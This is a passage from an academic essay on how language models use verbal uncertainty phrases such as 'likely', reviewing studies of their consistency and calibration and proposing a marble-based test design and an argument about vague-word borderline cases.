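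A model might also use such words consistently but in its own way. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models do this, using 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They measured confidence in a statement by how rarely other sampled answers contradicted it, then averaged this measure over all statements using a given phrase. For GPT-5, these averages predicted confidence in new statements with an average error of 0.11 on the same set of questions and 0.26 on different sets. Liu and Cohan conclude that models do not apply even their own scale reliably.

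However, the average can change even if the model's use of the word does not. Suppose a model says "likely" whenever its confidence is 0.6 or 0.9. If four-fifths of those statements are at 0.9 on an easy set of questions, the average is 0.84. If four-fifths are at 0.6 on a hard set, the average is 0.66. GPT-5's averages tended to be higher on sets where it was more accurate, as this explanation predicts. A better measure is how often the model uses the word at each level of confidence.

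We can avoid estimating a model's confidence by telling the model the probability. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave 100 sampled predictions of an event's probability to nine models, including GPT-5.4. The models then chose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". They usually chose the same phrase when a prompt was repeated, but their choices did not always follow the order of the probabilities. Stating the most probable value did not solve the problem, so the errors came at least partly from how the models chose phrases.

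This test checks the order of a model's phrases, not whether people would use them in the same way. A model that always chose phrases that were somewhat too strong could still do well. A fuller design would have three steps:

1. **Test the word with a known probability.** State how many of the 100 marbles in a vase are red, and ask whether drawing a red one is "very likely". Repeat this for every number from 0 to 100, and ask people the same questions.
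2. **Test the credence without the word.** Run an ordinary calibration test on factual questions, taking the model's confidence from numbers or repeated answers.
3. **Test them together.** Have the model answer the factual questions in words, and check whether people in the first step would accept each phrase at the model's measured confidence.

Nora would fail the first step because she would call red "very likely" when only 55 marbles are red. Omar would pass the first step but fail the second.

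The third step matters because speakers may use words differently when describing marbles than when describing their own answers. Ulmer and colleagues note that people hedge to be polite, especially to someone of higher status. Zhou and colleagues found that the people who rate answers for training are biased against expressions of uncertainty, so models may also learn to avoid hedging.

### Whether calibration measures graded meaning here

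One might object that calibration does measure how a speaker applies a vague word when that word is "likely". We can check whether it rained on the days that Nora called rain "very likely", whereas no outcome would settle whether a man who is 180 cm is tall. If we also know what probability listeners take "very likely" to mean, we can compare it with how often it rained, and Nora will score worse if she chose the wrong words.

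The objection is partly right. Linguistic calibration is sensitive to the choice of words, and it can show that a speaker's use of "very likely" misleads listeners. But the outcomes show only how often it rained. We learn what "very likely" means to listeners from surveys, and without them we could not score Nora's phrase as too strong.

Speakers can also get equally good scores with very different application curves for a word. Suppose listeners take "likely" to mean 0.7, and two forecasters both assign well-calibrated probabilities. One says "likely" only at 0.7, while the other says it equally often at 0.5 and 0.9. When either forecaster says "likely", the event happens 70% of the time, so both have perfect linguistic calibration.

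Outcomes do not settle whether "likely" applies in a borderline case. Someone who knows that a vase holds 55 red marbles may be unsure whether drawing a red one is "likely", and drawing a marble will not help them decide. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, face a related limit when they rewrite a model's answers to convey the right confidence. They represent each phrase by the average probability that readers take from it and by how closely readers agree. They use the rate of correct answers to correct the average but not the level of agreement, because that rate does not show how much readers should agree about a word.
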